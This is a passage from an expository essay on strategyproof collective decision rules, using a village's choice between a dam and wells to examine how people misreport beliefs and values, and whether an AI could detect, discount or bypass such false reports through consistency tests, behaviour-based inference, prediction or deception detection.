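By lying, Ana gives up the event she thinks most likely but ensures that it goes to an ally. To prevent this, a rule must pass a stricter test, which Bahel and Sprumont call super-strategyproofness in their *Online Appendix*. For any group a person belongs to, lying must not raise the probability, by that person's own beliefs, that the group controls the outcome. The rules in the theorem pass this test. They also prevent joint lies in which everyone involved gains, whereas under VCG Ana and Chen could both gain by lying together.

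With only two people, assigning states is the same problem as dividing goods without money, with a state's probability corresponding to a good's value. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (2017) independently solved the goods version, showing that the only truthful methods are combinations of picking from menus and exchanging fixed bundles. These match the dictatorial and consensual parts.

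As with random dictatorship, the group can never choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In Bahel and Sprumont's example, two people each value the other's favourite at 0 and a third outcome at 0.99, but the rule can't pick it in any state. If they swap events and each is 70% sure of the one they receive, each expects a value of 0.7. The swap would beat the compromise for both only if they were more than 99% sure of opposite events.

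Swapping improves on a fixed split of the states, because it happens only when both people expect to gain. But dictatorship is the only strategyproof and unanimous rule whose plans are always Pareto-optimal by people's own beliefs.

### Treating everyone alike

These rules treat people differently based on who they are. Ana gets early snow by default, for example, and a group of equals might object. An anonymous rule gives the same result if people exchange ballots, but Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, notes that no rule in this model is anonymous, strategyproof and unanimous at once.

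Bahel therefore weakened unanimity. Among the plans made up of outcomes that the rule sometimes allows in each state, the rule must pick the one that everyone likes best, if there is one. Every rule that passes splits into separate parts that each cover some of the states. Within a part, the outcome is either fixed in advance or one of two named outcomes.

Bahel's example is ten school friends planning a reunion without knowing the weather. Some activities are possible only in certain weather, so the available outcomes differ by state. For cloudy and sunny days, the rule might offer only the beach and an amusement park. If at least seven friends prefer the beach, they go there in either weather, and if at most three do, they go to the park. With four to six beach supporters, all ten vote on whether to go to the beach when it's cloudy and the park when it's sunny, or the reverse. Each friend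 wants their preferred activity in the weather they think likelier, so their votes reveal something about their beliefs. Everyone's vote must count equally here, or someone could gain by pretending to prefer the other activity.

Another kind of part gives power to a lone dissenter. On rainy, snowy or windy days, the choice is between films and volleyball. If exactly one friend prefers films, that friend names which of the three kinds of weather they think is most likely, and the group watches films only in that weather. This is anonymous because any of the ten friends could be the dissenter. The remaining kinds are a plain vote with a quota and a more complicated series of votes in which the number of supporters determines which plans people choose between.

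All of these parts are strategyproof, but someone has to choose the two outcomes beforehand, so the friends might never get to skydive on a sunny day even if they all prefer it. The model also makes the strange assumption that a day at the beach is worth as much under cloud as in sunshine.

Anonymity is easier to achieve if people don't think in probabilities. Demeze-Jouatsa (2021), in *Ambiguous Social Choice Functions*, considered voters who judge a plan by its worst possible outcome, then by the second worst, and so on. These voters ignore how likely each state is, so they have no beliefs to misreport. For them, a unanimous rule is strategyproof exactly when the plan's possible outcomes are always exactly the favourites of a fixed set of voters. That set can include everyone, so the rule can treat all voters alike. In that case, both the dam and the wells would have to be possible in the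 valley, and Ana couldn't remove the wells by lying.

### When honesty has to be obvious

A strategyproof rule helps only if people realise that honesty is their best choice. Li (2017) proposed a stricter standard in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. Honesty is obviously best if, at every point where a person could first depart from it, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

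Li illustrates this with an item worth $10 to you. In a sealed second-price auction, an honest bid of $10 might win nothing, while a bid of $11 might win the item for $5. To see that $11 is no better, you have to notice that whenever a bid of $11 would win for $5, a bid of $10 would too. In an auction where the price rises until only one bidder remains, you can see directly that you should stay in while the price is below $10, because quitting gets you nothing and staying can't do worse if you leave at $10.

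In Li's laboratory experiment, people played their best strategy significantly more often when it was obvious. This was true for all three pairs of mechanisms, even after five rounds with feedback. Li also proved that obviously strategyproof rules are exactly the ones an organiser can run when each participant can check only what they see for themselves. This would matter if the valley didn't trust whoever collects the reports.

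The swap rule fails Li's test. If Ana is honest, the worst case is that Ben wants the river and won't swap, which leaves her with an expected 0.4. If she claims that the wells are her favourite and that early snow is more likely, the best case is that Ben wants the dam, which gives her 0.88. She can rule out the lie only by comparing her honest and false reports for each report Ben might make.

Asking the questions in a different order wouldn't fix this. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, proved that in Bahel and Sprumont's model, the only unanimous rules that can be made obviously strategyproof are dictatorships. Suppose Ana and Ben each control at least one state. In one case, Ana honestly names the dam and Ben names an outcome she hates. In the other, she names something she likes almost as much as the dam, and Ben names the dam. She prefers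 the second case, so honesty isn't obviously best for her if her answer is the first to separate the two cases. The same argument applies to Ben, and one of them has to be the first to give a different answer, so only one person can control any states under an obviously strategyproof rule.

This may be too strict a test of what people can understand. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people can also find the best strategy by comparing similar strategies and making one small improvement at a time. It cites an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) in which bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price settle the auction. This format isn't obviously strategyproof, yet it closed about half of the gap in honest bidding between a sealed auction and a rising-price auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. Letting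 people bid as the price rose, the feature that makes honesty obvious, closed only another 12% of the gap, which wasn't statistically significant.

The swap rule does well by Zhang's standard. Whichever event Ana expects to get, she can see that she does best by naming her true favourite. Once she has named it, she can see that she wants the more likely event. These two simple corrections turn any lie into the honest report, so a patient explanation might be enough to persuade her to report honestly.

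### When the event changes what the wells are worth

The snow was a convenient example because it doesn't affect the value of anything the valley might build. But the state of the aquifer does affect those values, and in that case the swap rule rewards lying.

Suppose the group will drill a test borehole before building. By default, Ana chooses what to build if the aquifer is cracked, and Ben chooses if it is sound. Ana thinks it is sound with probability 0.7. Ben thinks it is probably cracked, but wants wells either way for the ancestors' sake. If both are honest, they swap cases, and Ana gets the dam if the aquifer is sound and dry wells if it is cracked, which she values at 0.7 overall. If she claims to think it is cracked, they don't swap, and she gets the dam if it is cracked and working wells if it is sound, each worth 1 to her. She lies to keep control of the cracked case because her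 choice makes the most difference there, even though she thinks that case is less likely.

The group could try to repair the rule by treating working wells and dry wells as separate outcomes, each with a fixed value. But working wells are possible only if the aquifer is sound, and dry wells only if it is cracked. Bahel and Sprumont showed that when the available outcomes differ by state, people can swap or pick only among states with exactly the same outcomes available. The group would therefore have to fix in advance who has control if the aquifer is sound and who has it if the aquifer is cracked.

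The result is the same when values can vary freely between states. Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, proved that if people can hold any combination of preferences about the separate parts of a decision, a strategyproof rule must settle each part separately. Here the parts are the states, and if each has three or more possible outcomes, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that one fixed person chooses the outcome in each state. The valley could still have Ana choose when the aquifer is cracked and Ben choose when it is sound. That rule depends on what the borehole finds, but not on anyone's beliefs about what it will find.

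### Sharing only some events

To use the swap rule, Ana and Ben need public events, such as early and late snow, and public names for the outcomes. They don't need to agree on everything that exists. In an example from *Language-based Decisions* (2021), everyone agrees that raising the minimum wage to $15 results in a minimum wage of $15, but they disagree about side effects such as job losses. Similarly, everyone can agree on whether the valley has a dam while disagreeing about the dam's other effects.

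Each person can keep those disagreements inside their own value for the outcome. If e is a public event, x an outcome and h a setting of person *i*'s hidden variables, then the value of x after e is

v_i(x | e) = Σ_h p_i(h | x, e) · u_i(h, x).

The swap rule remains strategyproof if this value is the same for every e. In other words, learning about the snow must not change people's beliefs about whether the dam or the wells would be good. The chosen plan must also not affect the snow, since each person reports only one probability for snow.

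Ben's world model could violate both conditions. Suppose he still gives early snow a 0.7 chance, but believes it would mean the ancestors have already abandoned the valley, so nothing built afterwards matters. He then cares only about what happens after late snow. If he reported honestly, he would swap that event away, so he should claim that late snow is more likely. If he thinks the ancestors send the snow in response to the plan, he has no single probability to report. The others can't tell from his report whether he holds either belief.

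The event should therefore be one that everyone considers unrelated to the decision but whose likelihood people dispute. A coin toss is unrelated, but people who agree that it is fair gain nothing by swapping heads for tails. A distant election might work, provided that Ben doesn't believe the decision could affect it through his ancestors.

### Sharing only the actions

If people share only the list of actions, they have no events to divide between them. Blume and colleagues showed how to construct states from each person's own preferences, but Ben cannot check a plan that depends on Ana's private states. The group must therefore choose a single action, which is equivalent to having only one state to assign, and whoever receives that state is a dictator.

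## Can an AI that knows a person's world model detect a false report?

In the impossibility results so far, people can submit any report that some possible person could honestly give. An AI that knew part of Ana's world model could reject reports that Ana herself couldn't honestly give. How many it could reject depends on which part it knew.

Her score for an action a is Σ_x p(x | a) · u(x). It depends on the hidden variables, whose possible settings are the outcomes x, on the probabilities p, and on the values u.

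| What the AI knows about a person | Which scores could be honest |
|---|---|
| Variables only | Any |
| Variables and values | Any between the values of the worst and best outcomes |
| Variables and probabilities | Only those that some set of values would produce |
| All three | Exactly one set |

In the third case, P is the table of probabilities, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. Honest scores must equal P·u for some list u of outcome values. Each outcome adds one unknown and each action adds one equation, so testing whether such a u exists can expose lies whenever there are more actions than outcomes.

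### Four actions and one hidden variable

Suppose the valley adds a fourth action, digging a single well, and Ben cares only about whether the ancestors are content. The AI knows the probability p that he gives to their being content under each action. If their contentment is worth g to him and their discontent b, his honest score for an action is b + p(g − b), so his honest scores must lie on a straight line when plotted against p.

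| | Dam | Untouched river | Single well | Wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the ancestors are content | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Honest scores | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exaggerated scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite scores | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

The AI can tell that the exaggerated scores are false. The first and last scores imply that b is 0 and g is 1, which would make the river worth 0.25 and the single well 0.5. But it can't rule out the opposite scores, because someone with Ben's beliefs who wanted the ancestors to be miserable would honestly report them.

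The test would also have caught Ana's original lie if the AI knew that she cares only about whether the valley has water. She is sure of water with the dam, sure of none if nothing is built, and gives the wells a 0.7 chance. Her true score for the wells must therefore be 0.7 of the way from the river's score to the dam's, and the 0.5 she reported is not.

Detecting a false report requires the AI to know her probability precisely. If a dry summer has lowered her probability to 0.5 and the AI hasn't noticed, it will accuse her of lying when she honestly reports 0.5. If the AI allows for an error of 0.15, it has to accept a report of 0.55, which is low enough to get her the dam.

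### When catching some lies is enough

Four actions have 24 strict rankings, but only two fit Ben's probabilities. One orders the actions from most to least likely to please the ancestors, and the other is the reverse. With so few possible reports, even a rule that adds up scores can become strategyproof.

Suppose each person cares about one two-valued variable, the AI knows everyone's probabilities, and the group rescales all scores to run from 0 to 1. Ben then has only two reports that pass the test, his honest scores s and their mirror image 1 − s. Let S be the total of everyone else's scores. If he is honest, the group picks the action *a* with the highest S + s. If he submits the mirror image, it picks the action *b* with the highest S − s. So

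S(a) + s(a) ≥ S(b) + s(b) and S(b) − s(b) ≥ S(a) − s(a).

Adding these together gives s(a) ≥ s(b), so the lie never gets him an action he likes better. A similar argument shows that he can't gain by having the group throw out his report, so the AI doesn't need a harsher penalty for reports that fail. People don't have to share probabilities or even variables for this to work, so Ana can care about water and Ben about the ancestors.

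A detector that misses some lies can still keep people honest without payments if those lies are harmless. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) gives a general method for working out which lies are harmless.

More hidden outcomes weaken the test. If Ana also cares whether her water comes from a dam or from wells, she has three outcomes to value and only three actions to score. Any scores she reports are then consistent with her probabilities. Her 0.5 would imply that she values water from wells at about 0.71.

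With four actions and three outcomes, the AI can still reject some reports. *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations* (2021) describes the geometry. Each action is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of its outcomes. A person's values set a direction, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the points lie in a plane. As the direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of points changes order twice. Barring coincidences, this gives 12 possible rankings out of 24. With four outcomes, all 24 are usually possible.

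Ruling out half the rankings may achieve nothing. Suppose the ancestors can be content, angry or gone, and everyone in the valley agrees on these probabilities but may value the outcomes differently:

| | Content | Angry | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Untouched river | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Single well | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wells | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 12 rankings form a ring in which each one differs from the next by a single swap of neighbouring actions. Each action is the favourite along one stretch of the ring, and each stretch borders two others with different favourites. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2025) proves that on any set of rankings connected in this way, a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must be dictatorial. So even an AI that knew everyone's beliefs exactly could not give this group a strategyproof rule that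 respects unanimity and avoids dictatorship, unless it also knew something about their values or the group used payments or chance.

### Inventing a variable

The test assumes that the AI knows a person's real probabilities. If it learned them by asking, the person could have lied about those instead.

A single yes/no variable that nobody can observe can justify any scores from 0 to 1, as it could for Ben, and Ana could invent one. She could claim to care only about pleasing a river spirit, then set each action's probability of pleasing it to match the score she wants to report. Pram and Schipper's rewards for revealing concepts avoided this problem only by assuming that people can hide concepts but not make them up.

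An AI could question her about the spirit, since a real believer should know what else offends it and how people made peace with it in the past. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study imperfect tests like this, where a person's chance of passing depends on the truth. They assume that anyone can fail on purpose, just as a good pianist can play badly but a bad one can't play well. A test can therefore confirm that someone knows something, but not that they don't. For example, Ben can show that he knows the rites for the ancestors, but Chen can't show that he has never seen the drilling records.

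Even then, a person could pass by knowing a world model without believing it. An anthropologist who had studied the valley might do better than Ben. It would probably help more to record everyone's world model before anyone knows what the group will have to decide, since people would not yet know which lies would be useful.

### A detector that catches only big lies

In this situation, which economists call partial verification, what a person can claim without getting caught depends on what is true. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) examines when the revelation principle still holds under partial verification. The principle says that if any procedure can produce the results a group wants, so can one that asks people for their preferences and makes honesty their best choice. Designers can therefore normally consider only procedures of this kind.

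Green and Laffont's answer is now called the Nested Range Condition, which *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes as necessary and sufficient. It requires that if someone whose true score is A can pass it off as B, and someone whose true score is B can pass it off as C, then the first person can also pass A off as C.

A detector that catches only big lies violates this condition. Suppose scores come in tenths and the AI catches any report more than 0.1 from the truth. Ana always wants the dam, but the group wants to build it only if her true score for the wells is 0.5 or less. If the group builds the dam whenever she reports 0.5 or less, she can get it with a true score of 0.6 by reporting 0.5. The group could instead require a report of 0.4 or less, which she can make undetected if her true score is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6. This gives the group the result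 it wants, but only because Ana lies when her true score is 0.5. No rule that relies on honest reports can do the same, since she could always report 0.5 when her true score is 0.6.

Ball and Kattwinkel restore honest reporting by separating the report from the test. Ana may report any score, and the group chooses a test based on her report. If she reports 0.5, the AI checks whether it would have believed a report of 0.4. It would have if her true score is 0.5, but not if her true score is 0.6, so she no longer has to lie to get the dam when the group wants her to have it. They prove that the revelation principle always holds in this set-up.

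Choosing the best tests can still be very difficult. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) showed that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. This holds even with only two possible results and everyone preferring the same one, as in Ana's example.

### Learning values from behaviour

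The AI might try to learn what Ben values by watching his choices. Even if he were perfectly rational, the AI might not be able to separate his beliefs from his values, because an outcome can be worth more to him in some states than in others. Real people also make mistakes, which makes their values even harder to infer.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They observe that any reward function can fit any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. They assume the AI can already predict everything the person will do, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help.

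The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. Another is that they value each thing they do purely for its own sake. If a realistic explanation is that Ben wants the ancestors to be content and plans fairly well, an equally simple one is that he wants them to be miserable and plans equally badly. To choose between these, the AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation.

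How much this matters depends on the lie. Suppose Ben has left offerings on the graves every week for years and then submits the opposite scores, as if he wanted the ancestors to be miserable. An AI that assumes he is roughly competent can conclude that the scores are false, and his neighbours would agree. But Ana only needs to misreport her values slightly. To tell from her behaviour whether working wells are worth 1 to her or 0.8, the AI would need a very accurate account of her biases, and its answer would depend on which account it assumed.

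De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an AI should also infer a person's values from their other values, because human values have a rational structure. For example, if Ana values her orchard, she presumably values water in August. Such inferences could help the AI notice a claim that doesn't fit her other values. The rational structure is a normative assumption, though a plausible one.

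### People who know the machine is watching

People who know that an AI will act on what it learns from their behaviour have a reason to behave misleadingly. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that watches several people work, infers what each of them wants, and then acts to maximise their total reward. Each demonstration works like a ballot, so Gibbard's theorem on voting procedures that use chance applies.

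The best false demonstration can also be easy to work out. One common method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of what it has seen. Suppose a robot sets everyone's daily water ration to the average that three people use. Ana wants a ration of 40 litres, and the others use 30 and 20. She can get it by using 70 litres a day (3 × 40 − 50) while the robot is watching. Fickinger and colleagues gave a fast algorithm for finding such demonstrations in more complicated tasks.

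Their remedy is to learn from behaviour that matters to people for its own sake. Let β be the weight a person gives to the direct results of their own work, compared with a weight of 1 for what the robot does later. Suppose the value of any completed task is a whole number from 0 to M. A person who works in a way that doesn't give them the best direct results then loses at least β, and can gain at most M by influencing the robot. If β is greater than M, everyone does best to work as they would if the robot weren't watching.

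Smaller weights also help. Fickinger and colleagues calculated, for a plurality vote with three people and three actions, the share of possible preferences for which a person's best vote depends on how the others vote. This share is a third if people care only about the result, and a ninth if they care equally about the direct consequences of their own vote. They also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. They think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where sending offensive messages has consequences.

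In the valley, the AI could watch how Ana uses her own garden well. To convince the AI that she distrusts the aquifer, she might have to stop using the well and let her vegetables die. But the dam is probably worth more to her than a summer's vegetables, so she might do it.

People who choose honestly also reveal little about compromises, because they demonstrate only their favourite actions. Fickinger and colleagues therefore had the robot ask each person to choose repeatedly, rewarding them only for actions they hadn't chosen before. This reveals second and third choices, but the robot may still fall far short of the best total when there are many actions.

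### Predicting one person's answers

An AI could also predict what a person would honestly report and treat a large difference between that prediction and the actual report as a sign of lying. Researchers have recently tested how well language models can imitate particular people, but mostly on surveys, where people have little reason to lie.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest tests of whether an AI can predict a person's survey answers. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received this material, without the answers it had to predict, and tried to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as each person would. It matched 72.8% of their answers. Always guessing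 the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

If an AI treated every mismatch between its prediction and a person's answer as a lie, it would wrongly flag about 27% of honest answers. Even comparing people's answers with the ones they gave two weeks before would wrongly flag about 20%. The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of how people behaved in economic games played for real money, which are closer to the valley's decision because people had something at stake.

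Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave models people's answers to more than 500 questions and had them predict those people's responses in 19 new studies. The predictions were off by an average of about 25% of the answer scale, compared with about 27% for a model that knew nothing about the person. The correlation between the predictions and people's real answers averaged only 0.20.

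In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results for 500 members of a German household panel, using 183 questions whose answers the models hadn't seen. With the best combination of model and method, the average error was about 21% of the scale, and the highest correlation was 0.59. The models may have done better because the questions came from the same survey as the background information.

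Ana's lie changed her score by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than the average error in either study. An AI with errors of this size could not distinguish her lie from an honest answer that it had predicted badly. The consistency test also requires the probabilities behind the predicted answers, such as how likely Ana thinks it is that the aquifer is sound.

People with unusual views would probably face the most false accusations. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, asked four models to complete a personality questionnaire as if they were the people who wrote particular Facebook posts. Reading the posts didn't consistently improve the models' answers. For people with very high or low scores, the models often stayed close to the average. These were older models, but an AI with the same tendency would expect Ben to think much like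 his neighbours, and would suspect him when he didn't.

### Judging an explanation

Instead of predicting Ana's score, the AI could ask her to explain it and judge whether she sounds honest. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled 25 years of results from 3,653 models built to detect lies from people's words. The models averaged 74.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Large language models did no better than simpler methods. Only about an eighth of the research reports used statements that someone could fully check, and fewer than a quarter of the models were tested on data from a different source than their training data.

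Suppose a detector correctly classifies 74.4% of honest reports and 74.4% of false ones. If one report in ten is false, about three-quarters of the reports it flags as false will be honest. If half are false, which is possible under a rule that rewards exaggeration, about a quarter of the flagged reports will be honest.

Language models do worse when they have no examples to learn from. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four models judge 700 statements, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time and judged 58.3% of the statements to be true. Half the statements were honest, so these figures imply that the models called about 37% of the honest ones lies and missed about 54% of the lies.

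Markowitz and Levine also gave the models extracts from research on seven theories of deception, but this didn't improve accuracy. The choice of theory mostly changed how often the models judged statements to be true, which was 32% of the time with one theory and 88% with another. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected* (2025) also found no notable gain in accuracy from using larger models.

Nearly two-thirds of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed were about fabrication, such as fake reviews. Ana can defend her false score of 0.5 without making up any evidence. She can truthfully describe the dry summer and a neighbour's failed well, and leave out the survey that made her fairly confident in the aquifer.

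## Can an AI discount exaggeration or do without reports?

An AI that can't tell which reports are false could assume that everyone exaggerates and correct for it. The simplest correction is to halve every score. If the group picks the action with the highest total, halving doesn't change the choice, because the totals stay in the same order. Ana still gets the dam by reporting anything below 0.6 for the wells.

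A discount matters when the AI compares the scores with something it doesn't discount, such as a cost. Suppose a regional fund will pay for the wells if they are worth at least 1.6 points to the valley. The honest total is 2.1, so the fund should pay. Halving the scores would reduce that total to 1.05, so people have to double their scores to make their true values count. Chen can report 0.8 instead of 0.4, but Ana would need to report 1.4 and Ben 2, and the scale stops at 1. If Ana and Ben both report 1, the halved total is 1.4, and the fund doesn't pay for the wells. Even if all three reported 1, the halved total would only be 1.5.

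The fund could lower its threshold, but it can't recover the information lost from the reports. Everyone whose true score is 0.5 or more now reports 1, so the AI can't distinguish someone who finds the wells acceptable from someone who has wanted them for years. If it responds by dividing the scores by four, everyone whose true score is 0.25 or more reports 1.

### Inflated reports that can still be decoded

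Without a top to the scale, the discount would be harmless, since people would double their scores and the AI would halve them again. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, worked out how far reports inflate in such cases. In one of their examples, a financial analyst knows that a stock's true value is x but wants investors to respond, on average, as if it were x + b. A fraction α of the investors believe whatever the analyst reports, and the rest see through it. If the analyst reports m, the average response is αm + (1 − α)x. This equals x + b when

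m = x + b/α.

If b is 0.1 and half the investors are credulous, the analyst adds 0.2. If only a tenth are credulous, the analyst adds 1. Either way, the sophisticated investors subtract b/α and recover the true value, while the credulous ones overestimate it by the same amount. The analyst has no reason to inflate further, because a higher report would push the average response past x + b.

Deterrents to lying, such as legal penalties, the work of faking evidence or a bad conscience, have a similar effect. Kartik and colleagues proved that even a tiny deterrent can make reports fully decodable, provided that each extra bit of exaggeration is deterred more strongly than the last and the scale has no upper limit.

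*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies scales that have a maximum. To distinguish themselves from people with slightly lower true scores, each person has to report slightly more than those people do, so reports reach the maximum before true scores do. The AI can then infer low true scores from the reports, but reports from people with high true scores bunch together at the top.

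For example, suppose true scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and each person wants the AI to believe a score 0.1 above the truth. Missing that target by d costs the person d², and a lie of size d costs a further d²/2. Kartik's equilibrium conditions then give:

| True score | Report | What the AI concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
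| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

Everyone whose true score is above about 0.76 reports 1, so the AI can only assign each of them their average true score. As lying becomes easier, reported scores bunch together more.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as if lying carries a penalty. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran a laboratory experiment in which people could send free messages, spend money to make themselves more credible, or both. Participants preferred the free messages, and Kartik's model, which assumes such a penalty, fitted their behaviour best.

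The valley doesn't fit these models well. They assume that everyone wants to push the AI's belief in the same direction, by an amount the AI knows. But Ana wants the wells to look worse than they are to her, while Ben has a reason to make them look better. An AI that used the table to decode her false 0.5 would read it as 0.32, which strengthens her lie. She also has no target to overshoot, since any score below 0.6 gets her the dam.

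### What a discount does to honest people

Kartik points out that if the AI expects people to inflate their scores, it will underestimate the scores of those who tell the truth, so even someone with no wish to mislead has to exaggerate to be understood. In the same example, the AI would read an honest 0.7 as 0.51. Teachers who write plain, accurate recommendation letters probably face this problem too.

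People with strong values can't protect themselves by exaggerating too, because their honest scores are already at the top of the scale. Ben's honest 1 for the wells looks the same as a 1 from someone whose true score is 0.6. If the AI knows that half of such reports are honest and the other half come from people at 0.6, its best estimate for all of them is 0.8, which is 0.2 too low for Ben and 0.2 too high for each exaggerator. Better statistics on how much people exaggerate on average wouldn't help him. The AI would have to know who is exaggerating, which discounting was meant to make unnecessary. Rationing strong claims across many decisions would help, but the people in the valley have only one decision to make.

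### Correcting for each person's best lie

A more ambitious AI might work out the best lie for each possible set of true scores, then reason backwards from the report. The revelation principle shows how little this can achieve. Let g be any procedure that turns reports into an action, including whatever corrections the AI makes along the way. Suppose that a person with true scores V_i has a best report s_i(V_i), whatever the others do. Now define a new rule:

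f(V_1, …, V_n) = g(s_1(V_1), …, s_n(V_n)).

The rule f takes each person's scores as true, works out which report to g would serve that person best, and applies g to those reports. Nobody can gain by lying to f, because f would then give g something other than their best report. So f is strategyproof, and it gives the same results as g does when everyone lies to g as well as they can.

An AI that corrects for everyone's best lie has only defined another rule, f, from true preferences to actions. If people can have any preferences, at least three actions can win, and f doesn't use chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that f must be dictatorial.

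In the valley, an AI might notice that Ana gains by lowering her score for the wells, and add 0.2 to whatever she reports. She would then offset this by reporting 0.3 instead of 0.5. If the AI tries to infer her true score from her best report, it can't, because reporting 0 serves her equally well whether the wells are really worth 0.1 or 0.95 to her.

A person's best report often depends on what the others submit, so there is no fixed s_i to build into the rule. A weaker version of the principle still holds, in which honesty is best for each person if they expect the others to be honest. The theorem doesn't rule out such rules, but to use one, the AI has to know what people expect of one another.

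Real costs of lying can make the revelation principle fail, just as a detector that catches only big lies can. In an example from Kephart (2017), *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, Pam is selling a crate of produce to Beth. Beth wants to buy it only if it is fresh or decent, but she can judge it only by its appearance. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. With dyes and scents, Pam can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, or rotten produce look fresh for 30.

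If Beth buys anything that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 to make rotten produce look decent and come out ahead, because a sale is worth 20 to her. So Beth should buy only what looks fresh. Pam will then spend 10 to make decent produce look fresh, but she won't spend 30 to do the same with rotten produce. Beth gets exactly what she wants, and no rule that makes Pam honest could achieve this. But Beth needs to know what each disguise costs, and Pam has to waste 10 on dye to sell decent produce.

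### Software that lies for its users

Declared-strategy voting, which Cranor and Cytron proposed in 1996, builds each voter's best lie into the procedure, much as f does. Voters tell the software what they really want. The software then simulates an election, repeatedly changing each person's ballot to whatever serves that person best, until no change would help anyone.

LeGrand, Roden and Cytron, in *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games*, apply this to video game players who must agree on how much of a shared store of magic to use. Suppose three players want to use 25%, 40% and 70%, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own figure. Their honest answers average 45%, but the third player could raise the average to 55% by claiming 100%. The software starts with every ballot at 0, then moves the third player's to 100% and the second's to 20%, leaving the first's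 at 0. The average is now 40%, and no one can get a result closer to their own figure by misleading the software.

The software has found the median of the three ideals and two imaginary votes at one third and two thirds. This is the same formula that gave the equilibrium when people lied about their beliefs. The software hasn't undone the exaggeration, because doing so would have returned 45%.

When the players have to divide a fixed resource among several uses, the software no longer protects against lies. In simulations by LeGrand and colleagues, a random false report brought the result closer to a player's ideal in about 2% to 7% of cases. These lies always improved the share for one use while worsening it for another.

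For a choice among separate actions, LeGrand and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility theorems may rule out a perfect method. For example, their software fails in the valley if Chen is replaced by a neighbour who ranks the river first, the dam second and the wells third. The software simulates a plurality vote in which the dam wins ties. It first casts each person's vote for their favourite, which produces a three-way tie, so the dam wins. The dam is Ben's worst result, so the software switches his vote to the river, which then wins by two votes to one. The river is Ana's worst result, but changing her vote can no longer stop it.

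If Ana had told the software that the wells were her favourite, they would have started with two votes, hers and Ben's. The neighbour couldn't have stopped them, and Ana would have got her second choice instead of her third. So Ana has a reason to deceive her own delegate, because the other voters' software reacts to how hers votes. One contributor to the 2010 discussion had expected that she would have no such reason.

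### Choosing without asking

An AI could also stop asking people anything, infer everyone's scores from what it already knows about them, and choose the action with the highest total. With no reports, nobody could misreport. Gibbard's theorem applies to procedures in which people's choices determine the result, so it would not apply if nothing they did could affect the AI's estimates. If those estimates were also accurate, the valley would get its wells and Ana could not prevent it.

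This argument is sound, but its two conditions are hard to meet. In the best of the tests described earlier, models' predictions of people's survey answers were off by an average of about a fifth of the scale. If the AI made an error of that size about Ben and put his score for the wells at 0.8, the wells' total would fall to 1.9 and the dam, Ben's worst outcome, would win even though nobody had lied.

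People would also argue about how the AI should infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't settle this, so somebody has to choose the assumptions. If one set of assumptions favours the dam and another favours the wells, Ana and Ben each have a reason to promote the one that suits them, whatever they think of its merits. In the 2010 discussion, one contributor asked how anyone could find the right way to extract people's preferences if those preferences determine which way is right, but then wondered whether this was a real problem, since knowing what kind of thing a preference is might narrow down the methods.

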